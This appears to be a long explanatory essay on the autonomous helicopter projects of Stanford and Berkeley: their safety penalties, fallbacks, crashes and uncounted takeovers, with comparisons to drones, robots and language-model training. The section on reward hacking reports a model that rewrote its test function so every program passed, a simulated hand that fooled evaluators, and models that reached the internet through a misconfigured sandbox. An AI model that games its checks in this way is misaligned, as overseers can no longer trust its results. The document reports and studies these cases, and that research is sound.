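The helicopter groups penalized unfamiliar states heavily in simulation. Bagnell and Schneider set a penalty of $10^6$ for leaving the region that their flight data covered, and Ng and colleagues set theirs at 50,000. The two numbers aren't comparable, because each depends on the scale of the project's other penalties.

The Berkeley program used its own calculations to detect when a simulated flight had gone too far from the recorded data. It made each prediction by fitting a line to recorded moments, giving nearby moments the most weight. Fitting a line takes at least two different points. Very far from the data, one recorded moment can outweigh the others so heavily that the computer in effect has only one point, and the equations no longer have a unique solution. When this happened, the program treated it as a crash, ended the simulated flight and subtracted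 50,000 from the score.

The penalty had to be large because every ordinary step also lost points, so a policy could otherwise have improved its score by ending the flight early. Suppose a mediocre policy loses 2 points a step. Ignoring discounting, it loses 3,500 points in a 35-second flight. Without the penalty, a policy that loses points at the same rate but leaves the region covered by the data after one second would lose only 100, and the search would select it. With the penalty, that policy loses 50,100.

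Even so, the penalty discouraged risk without forbidding it. The program averaged each policy's score over 30 simulated flights, so if the helicopter left the range covered by the data in one flight, the average fell by about 1,667 points, or slightly less than 1 point per step of a full flight. The policy could still win if its other flights raised the average by more than that.

The sudden penalty also made the search harder. A tiny change in the policy could cause one simulated flight to incur the penalty, lowering the average score by more than 1,600 points. Estimates of the score's slope near such a jump could be far off, and Ng and colleagues say the jumps worsened the estimates' numerical instability. After each step, their program checked whether the score had actually risen. If it hadn't, the program undid the step and tried a smaller one.

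The Berkeley scheme's test for leaving the data was lenient, because a computer can often calculate a prediction even when it is unreliable. A recorded moment at a distance of $d$ widths gets the weight $e^{-d^2/2}$, so one three widths away counts only about 1% as much as one in exactly the right place. Even if the nearest moment is that far away, the program can still fit its line if there are enough others at similar distances. The penalty therefore caught policies that flew far outside the data but missed those that flew where data were merely thin. Averaging over several models, as Bagnell and Schneider did, helps with thin data, because the predictions of plausible models differ most there.

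### Testing in simulation

A controller had to work in simulation before it was flown, but this did not guarantee that it would work on the real helicopter, as the μ-synthesis controller and the oscillating flip showed. Ng and colleagues mention that preliminary experiments with two other control methods on a similar helicopter also failed.

In the Stanford simulator, Abbeel and colleagues simulated the sensor noise, the program that estimated the helicopter's state and the filter that removed vibration from the measurements, as well as the helicopter's motion. Filtering out the vibration, which came mostly from the rotor blades, takes time, so the controller always acted on slightly old information. If the helicopter is turning at 300 degrees per second, a delay of a twentieth of a second makes the measured orientation 15 degrees out of date.

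In simulator tests, this delay and the noise in the estimated state harmed the controllers most, while random disturbances to the helicopter's motion seemed to matter little. A simulator with perfect, instant measurements would therefore have left out the worst problems. When the clouds came over, the trouble was also with knowing where the helicopter was.

People made the last check before a flight. In 2006 they chose the reward weights as part of this check, because the weights that inverse reinforcement learning produced were often unsafe to fly.

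### The fallback controller

The controller for the later Stanford flights solved a new planning problem twenty times a second, so it needed a fallback in case it could not find a solution in time. It started from its previous solution and made up to three rounds of improvements. If the result had not converged by then, it used an LQR controller computed before take-off for the whole manoeuvre. A twentieth of a second later, it started planning again from scratch, first with an artificially easy model of the helicopter and then with the actual model.

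On calm days, the helicopter flew airshows without in-flight planning, which showed that this fallback could control it. Flying an airshow this way is a much harder test than relying on the fallback for a twentieth of a second.

The precomputed controller works well only near the planned path, because its linear approximations of the dynamics were made for that path. A strong gust can push the helicopter far from the path, where planning is also more likely to fail, so this fallback was probably least reliable when the program was most likely to use it. Koppejan and Whiteson lost the 2009 competition because of a fallback with much the same problem. The Stanford group doesn't report how often its program used the fallback.

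### The first crash

None of these protections would have prevented the Stanford group's first crash, because a human pilot, not the computer, was flying. According to a footnote in Abbeel and Ng's 2005 paper, the pilot was exploring the helicopter's limits and moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This overstrained the rotor head, the assembly that holds the blades, and it broke apart in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng don't name the pilot or give a date, but the paper appeared before Oku joined the project.

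The pilot was collecting data, and large stick movements are the most efficient way to do that. When a program estimates how strongly a control affects the helicopter, its typical error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\text{size of the stick movements} \times \sqrt{\text{flying time}}}$$

Halving the size of the movements therefore means flying four times as long for the same accuracy. The group's usual 20 minutes of data would become 80 minutes, or ten tanks of fuel. This gives a pilot good reason to move the sticks hard, but doing so risks another crash.

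The crash also revealed a risk that the dynamics model could not represent, because the helicopter's state variables did not include strain on the rotor head. A model fitted to that flight could have predicted the motion accurately until the rotor head broke. A penalty for entering states outside the recorded data would not have helped either, and could have made things worse. Once the pilot had recorded the extreme movements, the program would have treated those states as familiar and safe.

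Limiting the size of the commands would not have been enough either. In the notes to its published flight data, the group warns that a computer should not send commands beyond the pilot's normal range, but the pilot's own commands presumably never left that range. In 2006 the group penalized rapid changes in the controls to stop its controllers from oscillating, and that penalty comes closer to addressing the actual danger.

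Abbeel and Ng used the crash as an argument against exploration policies, which would seek out such extremes on purpose. One accident under a human pilot is weak evidence about exploration algorithms, but it is stronger evidence that demonstrations are not automatically safe. The 2005 theorem replaces the computer's exploration with a teacher's flights, but a teacher who is trying to produce informative data may take more risks than one who is only demonstrating the task.

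The group was more careful where large movements were clearly dangerous. Near the ground, the air that the rotor pushes down changes how the helicopter flies, and the researchers found this effect hard to model because nobody could safely make large control inputs there. For landings without engine power, they settled for a simple correction to the predicted height, estimated from flight data. They tested long glides separately from complete landings to check that the controller could keep the rotor turning fast enough. For these tests, they reduced the engine to idle, which disconnected it from the rotor, instead of switching it off.

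### No proof for the whole system

Abbeel and colleagues offered no mathematical guarantee that their complete system would not crash. They note that its controllers inherit some general robustness from LQR. A simple example shows what this means. Suppose that an error $x$ grows by itself at the rate $a$ and that a control input $u$ pushes back with strength $b$:

$$\dot x = a\,x + b\,u, \qquad u = -k\,x$$

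For a cost of $q x^2 + r u^2$, added up over time, LQR chooses the gain $k$ so that

$$b\,k = a + \sqrt{a^2 + \frac{q\,b^2}{r}}$$

If $q$ is positive, this is always more than $2a$. If the real control has only a fraction $m$ of the strength in the model, the error changes at the rate $a - m\,b\,k$, which is negative whenever $m$ is at least one half. So the controller would still bring the error back to zero if the control were only half as strong as expected.

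This result assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. The Stanford controller used estimates from a Kalman filter, and the control theorist John Doyle showed in 1978 that an LQR controller combined with such a filter has no guaranteed margin. The combination may be robust in practice, but an engineer has to check each case. Abbeel and colleagues also note that the general theory doesn't address the specific changes that can affect a helicopter, such as changes in its mass, its engine or the density of the air, and that it leaves out the benefits of planning during the flight.

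From a large number of successful flights and extensive simulation, the researchers judged the system "nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the maneuvers performed". They add that a record of success is also the only guarantee anyone has of a human pilot's reliability.

Nobody can prove that a pilot won't make a mistake, so the comparison is fair to that extent. But people have long experience of how pilots fail, and a good pilot can often recognise an unfamiliar problem and land. The Stanford computer could beep when it lost the camera, but a human had to land the helicopter. The controller's successful flights therefore came from a system that included an expert ready to rescue it.

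### Crashes and takeovers that nobody counted

Neither the 2010 article nor the project's website gives the number of crashes, takeovers or autonomous flights. Abbeel and Ng mention "our first crash", which suggests that there were others, but they don't describe any. Coates's 2012 dissertation, *Demystifying unsupervised feature learning*, is about a different subject. The only published description of a takeover, which happened when the camera lost track of the helicopter, appeared in a newspaper.

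The number of takeovers matters most, because a good safety pilot hides a controller's failures. Suppose one flight in 20 would crash without help, and the pilot saves nine out of ten of those. Only one flight in 200 then crashes. The group would have about a 61% chance of completing 100 flights without a crash, even though the pilot would have to step in about five times. Someone who counted only crashes might conclude that the controller was very reliable.

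The count of 25 undamaged landings without engine power is the project's best reliability figure because the number of attempts is also reported. For the airshows, Abbeel and colleagues show flights they call representative, and readers have to trust that choice.

The missing numbers matter more for the uses the group had in mind than for research in an empty field. The Stanford press release mentions searching for land mines and mapping wildfires. Ng said the controllers for such work would have to be very reliable and fly perhaps as well as the world's best human pilots. A helicopter over a wildfire may be too far away for the safety pilot to see, so it would lack the protection that mattered most at Stanford.

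Regulators of full-size aircraft demand far stronger evidence. A long-standing benchmark for large civil aircraft, including transport helicopters, is that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone can't establish this, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years of continuous flying by 1,000 helicopters. Manufacturers therefore have to analyse how each part can fail, add backups and show that the software meets its written requirements.

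A learned controller fits this process badly because its behaviour comes partly from data rather than from an engineer's written requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stop learning before approval, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for AI in aviation. The Stanford group improved its airshow by refitting the dynamics model and computing a new controller between flights. Under rules for fixed models, each new controller could need its own approval.

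## Later drones, robots and language models as tests of the helicopter lessons

The Stanford group turned to demonstrations because its engineers could not specify a flyable path for a manoeuvre like the tic-toc. Later projects differ in how much they rely on demonstrations. The fastest autonomous drones with published training methods learn in simulation from a hand-written reward, without human demonstrations. Robot arms usually start from demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. Developers of language models start with demonstrations, then ask people to compare the model's answers, and then use rewards.

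### Racing drones that learn from reward alone

Most of these drones are quadrotors, which have four rotors with blades set at a fixed angle and steer by changing the speed of each motor. *HyperDrone* (2026), a paper on fast drone simulation, notes that learning from human demonstrations now dominates work on robot arms but is less common for drones. *MAD* (2026) suggests a likely reason. A policy that copies an expert depends on the quality of the demonstrations and how well they cover the situations it will meet, which is hard to guarantee for aggressive flight among obstacles.

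Drone researchers who train policies on expert demonstrations often use a computer program as the expert. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a policy in simulation to copy an optimal controller. The controller had information that a real drone would lack, while the policy used only onboard sensor data. The policy then flew barrel rolls and loops on a real quadrotor without further training. A simulated expert doesn't tire and can show the right action in any state, including those a human pilot would be afraid to enter.

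Racing drones need no expert to learn from, because the goal is easy to score. Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, learned by reinforcement learning and in 2022 became the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. It won 15 of 25 races against three champions, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. If the races were independent, that result is compatible with a true win rate from 39% to 79%, so it shows that Swift could compete with champions but not that it was better than them.

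In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. The organisers built the drones and allowed only one camera and a set of motion sensors on board, with no outside tracking. Each race was two laps through eleven gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons that sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 28 metres per second.

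The tournament is better evidence of the drone's speed than of its reliability. The drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. But the results list no finishing times for the three champions in their heats against the drone, or for the drone in the final.

The Delft team relied on several ideas from the helicopter projects. Its members fitted the constants of their simulator to recordings of fast flights by linear regression, as the Stanford group had done. They then varied the constants from one simulated flight to the next, many of them by 40% or 50%, which is Bagnell and Schneider's averaging over models on a larger scale. Their reward for progress also resembles the one that Ng and colleagues used in 2003. If $d_k$ is the distance to the next gate at step $k$, the drone earns

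$$\min\big(d_{k-1} - d_k,\; v_{\max}\,\Delta t\big)$$

Flying away from the gate loses at least as much reward as flying towards it earns, so the drone can't gain reward by going back and forth. The reward also avoids the problem of the lagging set point, because it depends on the distance to a gate instead of to a moving target. The cap discourages dangerously fast flying. With $v_{\max}$ at 10 metres per second and steps of a hundredth of a second, the drone earns at most 0.1 points a step for progress, so flying at 15 metres per second increases the risk of a crash without earning any more.

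Even in a race, the first reward left something out. An early policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum almost all the time, and they overheated. The simulator had no term for heat, so the policy lost nothing by it. Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the motor commands,

$$\max\big(|u_k - u_{k-1}| - c,\; 0\big)$$

with $c$ at half the motor's range for the fastest network, so that moderate changes cost nothing. The Stanford group had cured its oscillating flip in nearly the same way in 2006. The Delft team also had to penalise the drone for turning its camera away from the next gate. In simulation the policy always received its exact position, so it had no reason to keep the gates in view. Both penalties made up for things that the simulator left out, as the 2006 penalty probably did.

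The simulator predicted finishing times well but predicted crashes poorly. Every network finished about 90% of its simulated runs. On the real track, the slowest and most reliable one completed 88.4% of 43 flights, and the network that won the time trial completed five of seven. In both of its crashes, hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and the drone lost track of its position. After the team replaced implausible readings with the dynamics model's predictions, the network completed all three of its remaining flights. The Stanford researchers had likewise found that errors in estimating the helicopter's state harmed their controllers more than random disturbances to its motion did.

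### A crash, a recovery and other drones on the track

In January 2026, at the same event's second season, the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the institute's team had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, told the Khaleej Times, in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, that the human pilot, unlike the drone, could recover from a mishap.

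The Delft team's method suggests one way this weakness can arise. Its simulator ended a training flight whenever the drone hit a gate, so the policy never practised flying after a collision. Pomerleau's recordings of careful driving had a similar gap. Reinforcement learning can fill such gaps, but only if the designers let the simulated flight continue after a collision. It is not known whether the Abu Dhabi team trained its drone in the same way.

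Other drones on the track are harder to prepare for than gates. In a four-drone race in 2025, the Delft drone flew into a slower competitor because it could not detect other drones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained alone and raced four copies of it in simulation. The copies all chose the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

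To fix this, they trained each policy in simulated races against earlier versions of itself and against policies trained by other methods. In 64,000 simulated races, the resulting policy averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, against 4.93 for policies trained alone, and had about half as many collisions. The policies trained alone still took first place most often, although they failed to finish most of their races. If only first place counts, a reckless policy may score better, so a designer who wants a safe racer has to include safety in the reward.

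On a real track, the policy also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Its best time for three laps flown alone was 16.07 seconds, and Schaepper's was 17.11. In five head-to-head races, the policy finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average, typically crashing as he tried to catch up. Five finishes out of five are compatible with a true finishing rate as low as 48%. A motion-capture system around the track supplied the policy with the drones' positions, whereas Schaepper flew by a video feed, so the comparison has the same limitation as the 2003 one between the Berkeley helicopter and Yamaha's pilot.

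### Aerobatics without a recorded pilot

Aerobatics is a closer test of the Stanford group's reasons, because a flip has no finish line. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the traditional approach as planning a path and then tracking it, which is how the Stanford group worked. The researchers instead trained a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, adjusting the starting states to the policy's current skill so that the task grew harder as the flying improved. Their real drone flew repeatedly through a moving gate while upside down. A path recorded in advance would have been little use, since nobody knew where the gate would be.

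Abbeel and colleagues had suggested learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a planner string them together. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026) comes close to that. Its drone learned to roll, flip, circle a point and hover on command, but people combined the commands into longer routines and still decided what counted as a good one. In one routine, a flip command came a tenth of a second after a roll command, the drone began a circle 0.6 seconds later, and it ended in a hover.

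These flights weaken the case for using demonstrations to set target paths, at least for an aircraft that engineers can simulate well. The Stanford group may still have needed demonstrations in 2008, because helicopters are harder to model than quadrotors and its general model made large errors during aerobatics. A policy trained in a simulator based on that model could easily have learned to exploit the errors.

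Some engineers also still refit the model between flights. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), engineers usually train drone policies in simulation and keep them fixed in flight, and some correct the simulator with data from real flights and then retrain. The Stanford group followed the same procedure for its airshows. Learning during real flight is still difficult because of crashes and a shortage of data, both of which the helicopter groups knew well.

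### Robots that begin with human demonstrations

Robot arms in kitchens and factories handle objects that are hard to simulate, such as cloth, cables and loosely fitting parts, so researchers often begin by recording a person steering the robot by remote control. They use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. This training is behavioural cloning, which researchers can follow with reinforcement learning on the real robot.

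In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practice raised robots' success rate on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. When a person could guide them through parts they had not mastered, the robots needed less practice and reached up to 100%. The network that controlled the robots also supplied the reward, by estimating from images how far the task had progressed. Its developers trained it on examples of stalled and reversed progress as well. A reward that misses these can lead to the same failure as with the bicycle that circled near its starting point.

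People do more in these projects than the helicopter's safety pilot did, because their interventions become training data. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections to estimate which parts of a movement have to be exact. Suppose an operator corrects a robot as it inserts a plug, and the corrections vary by 1 millimetre sideways and 5 millimetres in height. *BEE* weights each direction by the inverse of the variance, so sideways precision counts 25 times as much as height. The Stanford algorithm used the differences between a pilot's attempts mainly to remove errors. *BEE* also uses the differences between corrections to estimate how much an error matters, which is part of what the helicopter researchers had to decide by hand when they chose reward weights.

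*BEE* succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of practice. These figures compare ways of running the second stage, so they don't show how much that stage added to the demonstrations. *BEE* also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real-world tasks, a count the helicopter groups never published for their own work.

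Interventions can be poor demonstrations, however. *ROVE* (2026) points out that a humanoid robot's body and hands are so hard to steer remotely that people's rescues are often hesitant or wrong, and a robot that copies them learns the hesitation. The researchers instead trained a second network on both good and bad attempts to estimate how promising each situation was, and used its estimates to decide what to learn from. The Stanford group faced the same problem with a pilot who drifted during flips, and dealt with it by adding its own advice.

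### Comparing what nobody can demonstrate

All these methods need either a person who can perform the task, at least roughly, or an engineer who can score it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do without both by having people compare pairs of attempts. One task was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody could have controlled its joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, and a reward for a graceful one is awkward to write, but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

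The program showed a person pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. It then fitted a reward function to the answers. The usual assumption is that if clips 1 and 2 have total rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the person prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

The person picks the better clip 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three. The program looks for the rewards that make the person's actual choices most likely, trains a policy on them, and shows the person new clips from the improved policy. The simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

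Merk and colleagues used this approach for the drone acrobatics described earlier. Their annotator looked at 1,064 pairs of simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long, and gave a preference for 1,000 of them. Training and labelling took 4 hours and 43 minutes in total. The annotator had also written the reward by hand, so the low agreement between the preferences and the reward, 60.7%, can't be due to two people having different ideas of a good loop. It shows that someone can understand a manoeuvre and still leave much of what they know out of a formula. The drone later learned a vertical figure of eight from comparisons alone.

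Merk and colleagues note that an annotator comparing flights can see their shape but not their energy use or rotation rates, and may judge the same flight differently from another angle. An annotator watching on a screen would not have noticed the Delft drone's motors overheating. The study also used only one annotator, so it doesn't show whether other people would agree on what a good loop looks like.

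### How developers train language models

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a sequence of further training that became a standard recipe, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

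1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is behavioural cloning, with its risk of compounding errors.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learns a reward from the rankings, much as in the backflip experiment.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more of that reward.

Developers have since added rewards that a program can compute without human judges, for example by checking the answer to a math problem or running tests on code. In practice, they mix and repeat the stages.

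The comparisons added substantially to what the model learned from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. As with the backflip, the people giving feedback could recognise answers better than the ones they would have written.

A learned reward is accurate only for answers similar to those that people have ranked, and a search for high scores tends to leave that range. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

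$$r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the model after the first stage. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{demo}}$, the penalty is $4.6\,\beta$. Like the Berkeley helicopter group's penalty for leaving its recorded data, this penalty keeps the search close to what people have recorded. It guards mainly against errors in the reward, while the helicopter penalty guarded against errors in the dynamics model.

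Helicopter projects fitted models of the aircraft's dynamics to flight data. When a language model only writes text, the dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the text so far plus one more word. The dynamics become unknown when the model runs commands on a computer or uses the internet, because it then acts on systems that its developers did not build.

### A model that rewrote its own test

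*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. For coding, the developers of a training task typically give a model an old version of some software and a description of a fault, then run hidden tests on the model's repair. Because the program computes the reward from these tests, a model that passes them without correctly repairing the fault earns the same reward as one that repairs it.

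*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that, during reinforcement learning on coding problems, rewrote the function that tested its programs. It replaced the checks with statements that only printed a message, so every program passed, correct or not. The researchers had let the model edit the test in order to study such behaviour, but they had not suggested that it do so. They stress that real training systems are not usually set up this way, and that removing the permission would be easier than their own remedy, which works on the model's internal activity.

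We therefore can't infer much from this case about how often reward hacking happens in practice, though it is good evidence that reinforcement learning will find a way to do it if one exists. Even with the test locked, a model can cheat in other ways. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that developers usually build a training task by copying a project's whole history and resetting it to an earlier date. The correct repair may still be in the copy, and a model can search for it instead of working out the answer.

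The lagging set point used in 2003 could also have rewarded worse flying. Ng and colleagues noticed this beforehand by thinking about the task. They could do this because the reward had only a few terms and everyone knew what a triangle should look like.

One way researchers now look for reward hacking is to score the same work twice. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models train on scores from an evaluator with exploitable gaps, and a stricter evaluator, not used in training, checks the results. A program that passes the first and fails the second has probably exploited a gap. Another approach uses tests that contradict the task, so that an honest solution can't pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used such tests and found that training a model to follow stated rules or values did not prevent it from hacking rewards after later reinforcement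 learning on exploitable tasks.

### Where the helicopter was the easier case

Observers can usually see when a helicopter is flying badly. One controller that performed flips perfectly in simulation made the real aircraft shake, and the researchers saw the fault and corrected it. Some damage still went unseen, such as the strain that broke the rotor head. Hidden failures are much more common with language models. If a model rewrites a test so that its program passes, anyone who sees only the score cannot distinguish the result from a real success, and the fault may surface months later, when someone uses the program.

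Seeing the result is also of little use unless somebody can judge it. Garett Oku could watch a flip and say whether it was a good one. In the 2017 comparison project, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object. Readers of a long legal argument or a large program are in a similar position, because a wrong answer can look convincing and checking it may take longer than writing the answer would have.

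Language models also differ from helicopters and drones in how many features matter. The 2006 helicopter reward had 24 features and the Delft drone's had eight terms, and each project still had to correct its reward or its weights after a trial. Nobody can list the features of a good answer to an arbitrary question, and this is a bigger problem than the amount of data needed. Under the formula in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 theorem, going from 15 features to 1,000 raises the sufficient number of demonstrations from about 19,000 to about 2.1 million, which is a lot for a helicopter pilot but not for a company that collects text. But the theorem assumes that the list of features is complete, and that assumption fails for language. Comparisons avoid the need for a list by letting people react to the whole answer, but they don't show what people reacted to.

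A person's chance to step in depends on how fast the system acts. The helicopter's safety pilot had perhaps half a second. An operator beside a robot arm often has longer, and the arm can simply stop, which a helicopter in flight can't. Racing drones are too fast for a person to rescue, so their designers build cheap aircraft and accept crashes. A language model that only drafts text is the safest of these systems in this respect, because nothing happens until a person acts on the draft. Once it can run commands by itself, it may take many steps before anyone has read the first, and some of them, such as deleting a file or sending a message, can't be undone by a person taking over.

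The helicopter groups could easily test in isolation. Their simulators produced only numbers, so a simulated crash could not damage anything, even if the programmers made mistakes. A coding model's test environment consists of real software on a real computer, and only its settings isolate it from other systems. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models reached real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

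## How researchers and the press retold the helicopter work

The Stanford flights became a stock example in news stories, surveys and writing about AI safety. Nearly everyone who retold them correctly said that a computer learned aerobatics from an expert's flying, but their accounts differ from the papers on how much the engineers contributed and which learning method the computer used.

### "Teach themselves to fly"

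Stanford's press release of September 2008 circulated under the headline *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*. The headline put quotation marks around "autonomous", but "teach themselves" was the more questionable phrase, because the helicopters learned from human demonstrations.

UPI (2008), a news agency, reported two days later that the helicopters learned by "watching" other helicopters. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* and New Atlas' *Robotic helicopter teaches itself how to fly aerobatics* repeated this without the quotation marks. In fact, Garett Oku flew a helicopter fitted with sensors while a computer recorded its motion and his stick inputs, and no helicopter watched another. Oremus correctly wrote in a local newspaper that the helicopter used telemetry to "watch" itself while an expert flew it.

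The coverage also contrasted learning with programming, more strongly in some outlets than in others. UPI wrote that the robots learned from an expert instead of having software engineers write instructions. That is roughly true of the target paths, since the engineers had tried and failed to write one for the tic-toc. AVweb's *Autonomous Helicopters Teach Themselves Aerobatics* said the robots learned instead of following pre-programmed software instructions. Live Science wrote that the robot learned "rather than using software to control flight", which is false, because a program written by engineers ran on the ground and calculated every command.

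Most of these stories name Oku, but Live Science treats the model helicopter he operated as the expert. New Atlas omits his name and says the machine outflies "the experts themselves", although the group's evidence concerns one pilot. Strickland's 2008 headline, *Helicopters Learn to Fly Themselves by Studying an Expert Pilot*, credits him without naming him.

Strickland and New Atlas also kept the central technical idea, that an algorithm worked out the path the pilot was aiming for. New Atlas reported that hand-written paths had been good enough for novice-level flips and rolls but not for harder stunts, which matches the 2010 article.

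Like the journalists, Eric Feron, a Georgia Tech professor who had worked on autonomous helicopters, told Live Science that "in a way" the machine teaches itself by watching an expert. This is partly right. Oremus describes the helicopter improving its technique in practice flights, and refitting the dynamics model to such flights nearly halved the position error in the first airshow. But the researchers decided when a flight was good enough and when to refit.

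### The researchers' own summaries

In a later encyclopedia entry on autonomous helicopter flight, Coates, Abbeel and Ng call the automated design of helicopter controllers a major success for reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning deserves the credit depends partly on what the term covers. They define a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, and LQR solves a special case of it. In the abstract of the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues had written "reinforcement learning (optimal control)", as if the two were the same. Someone who reserves "reinforcement learning" for learning by trial and error would give control engineering much of the credit for the aerobatics.

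The entry covers the classical methods, explaining LQR at length, but its claims about automation are harder to accept. Coates, Abbeel and Ng conclude that machine learning can automate each step of designing a controller, and they report that an entire airshow took an hour of work from scratch. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues also mention teaching new manoeuvres in less than an hour. But the researchers started each time from a dynamics model they had already built, and people still selected the good demonstrations and gave the program advice.

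The entry gives a simple rule for setting reward weights, which is to raise a feature's weight if the pilot does better than the controller on that feature. This is close to what the researchers did by hand in 2006. The entry presents it as inverse reinforcement learning and leaves out that the weights from the actual algorithm were often unsafe to fly. Coates, Abbeel and Ng write only that the method guided their choice of reward. That is accurate, but few readers would guess from it that people had picked the weights.

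The entry also updates some results, reporting that the helicopter had made more than 30 successful landings without engine power, up from 25, and had kept up the chaos manoeuvre for as many as 15 cycles. Without the number of attempted landings, the higher count is little better than the earlier one as evidence of reliability.

In an interview with Ng that insideHPC (2017) featured, Abbeel recalled that the helicopter work combined learning with a lot of domain expertise, which took a long time to acquire for every new application. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition with very little engineering specific to vision, which persuaded him to look for versions of reinforcement learning that also needed less expertise. His account of the helicopter work fits the papers better than the entry's claim that apprenticeship learning removes the need for arduous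 tuning by engineers.

He also expected practical systems to start by copying people and add reinforcement learning gradually, because learning from scratch is slow and not always safe. Developers of language models later followed the same order.

### Credit for inverse reinforcement learning

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe helicopter control as an early application that drew significant attention to the method. They write that inverse reinforcement learning recovered the pilot's preferences over 24 features, and that the helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from that reward. In the 2006 paper, however, the researchers chose the weights by hand. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract mentions only that a pilot's flying helped them find a reward. If other researchers remember the project the same way, some of the method's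 reputation comes from weights it did not produce.

Stuart Russell and Lawrence Saul were more careful in their commentary in Communications of the ACM. Russell had helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning to AI, and he and Saul noted that economists had long done something similar. They also explained that engineers had fixed the structure of the dynamics model in advance and that learning from scratch would have caused far too many crashes.

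The commentary describes the reward less accurately. It says that the expert's behaviour and its variability reveal the desired path and how heavily to penalise departures from it. The Stanford program used the variability to find the path, but the researchers chose the penalties. The commentary also describes aerobatics as a problem that had resisted traditional control theory, without mentioning that LQR, a standard tool of that theory, computed the helicopter's inputs.

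Brian Christian, who wrote the popular book *The Alignment Problem*, told the story in an interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). In his version, the helicopter learned stunts "just by watching" a pilot attempt them, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the pilot was trying to do. He said it could then perform a trick better than the pilot, even one the pilot couldn't complete.

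Christian is right that the program inferred an intention from imperfect attempts. But in the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues distinguish their method from inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". The pilot could also fly the manoeuvres, and the program received about five reasonably good demonstrations of each. It would probably have learned little from five failures.

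Christian also treats choosing the control inputs as the hard part and defining the reward as the easy part, a matter of whether the helicopter is upside down, climbing or crashing. For the tic-toc, nearly the reverse was true, because the group lacked a path that the helicopter could fly.

When Wiblin asked whether the method goes back and forth between inferring the goal and learning the behaviour, Christian replied that it isn't really a cycle. Wiblin's guess was closer to the 2004 algorithm, which alternates between the two until the learner matches the expert.

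These accounts vary in which parts of the human contribution they mention:

| Account of the helicopter | Hand-chosen weights | Advice about the manoeuvre | Classical control methods | Human ready to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Science | no | no | no | no |
| New Atlas | no | no | no | no |
| Oremus | no | no | no | yes |
| Communications of the ACM | no | no | in general terms | no |
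| Encyclopedia entry | in part | no | yes | no |
| Christian's interview | no | no | no | no |

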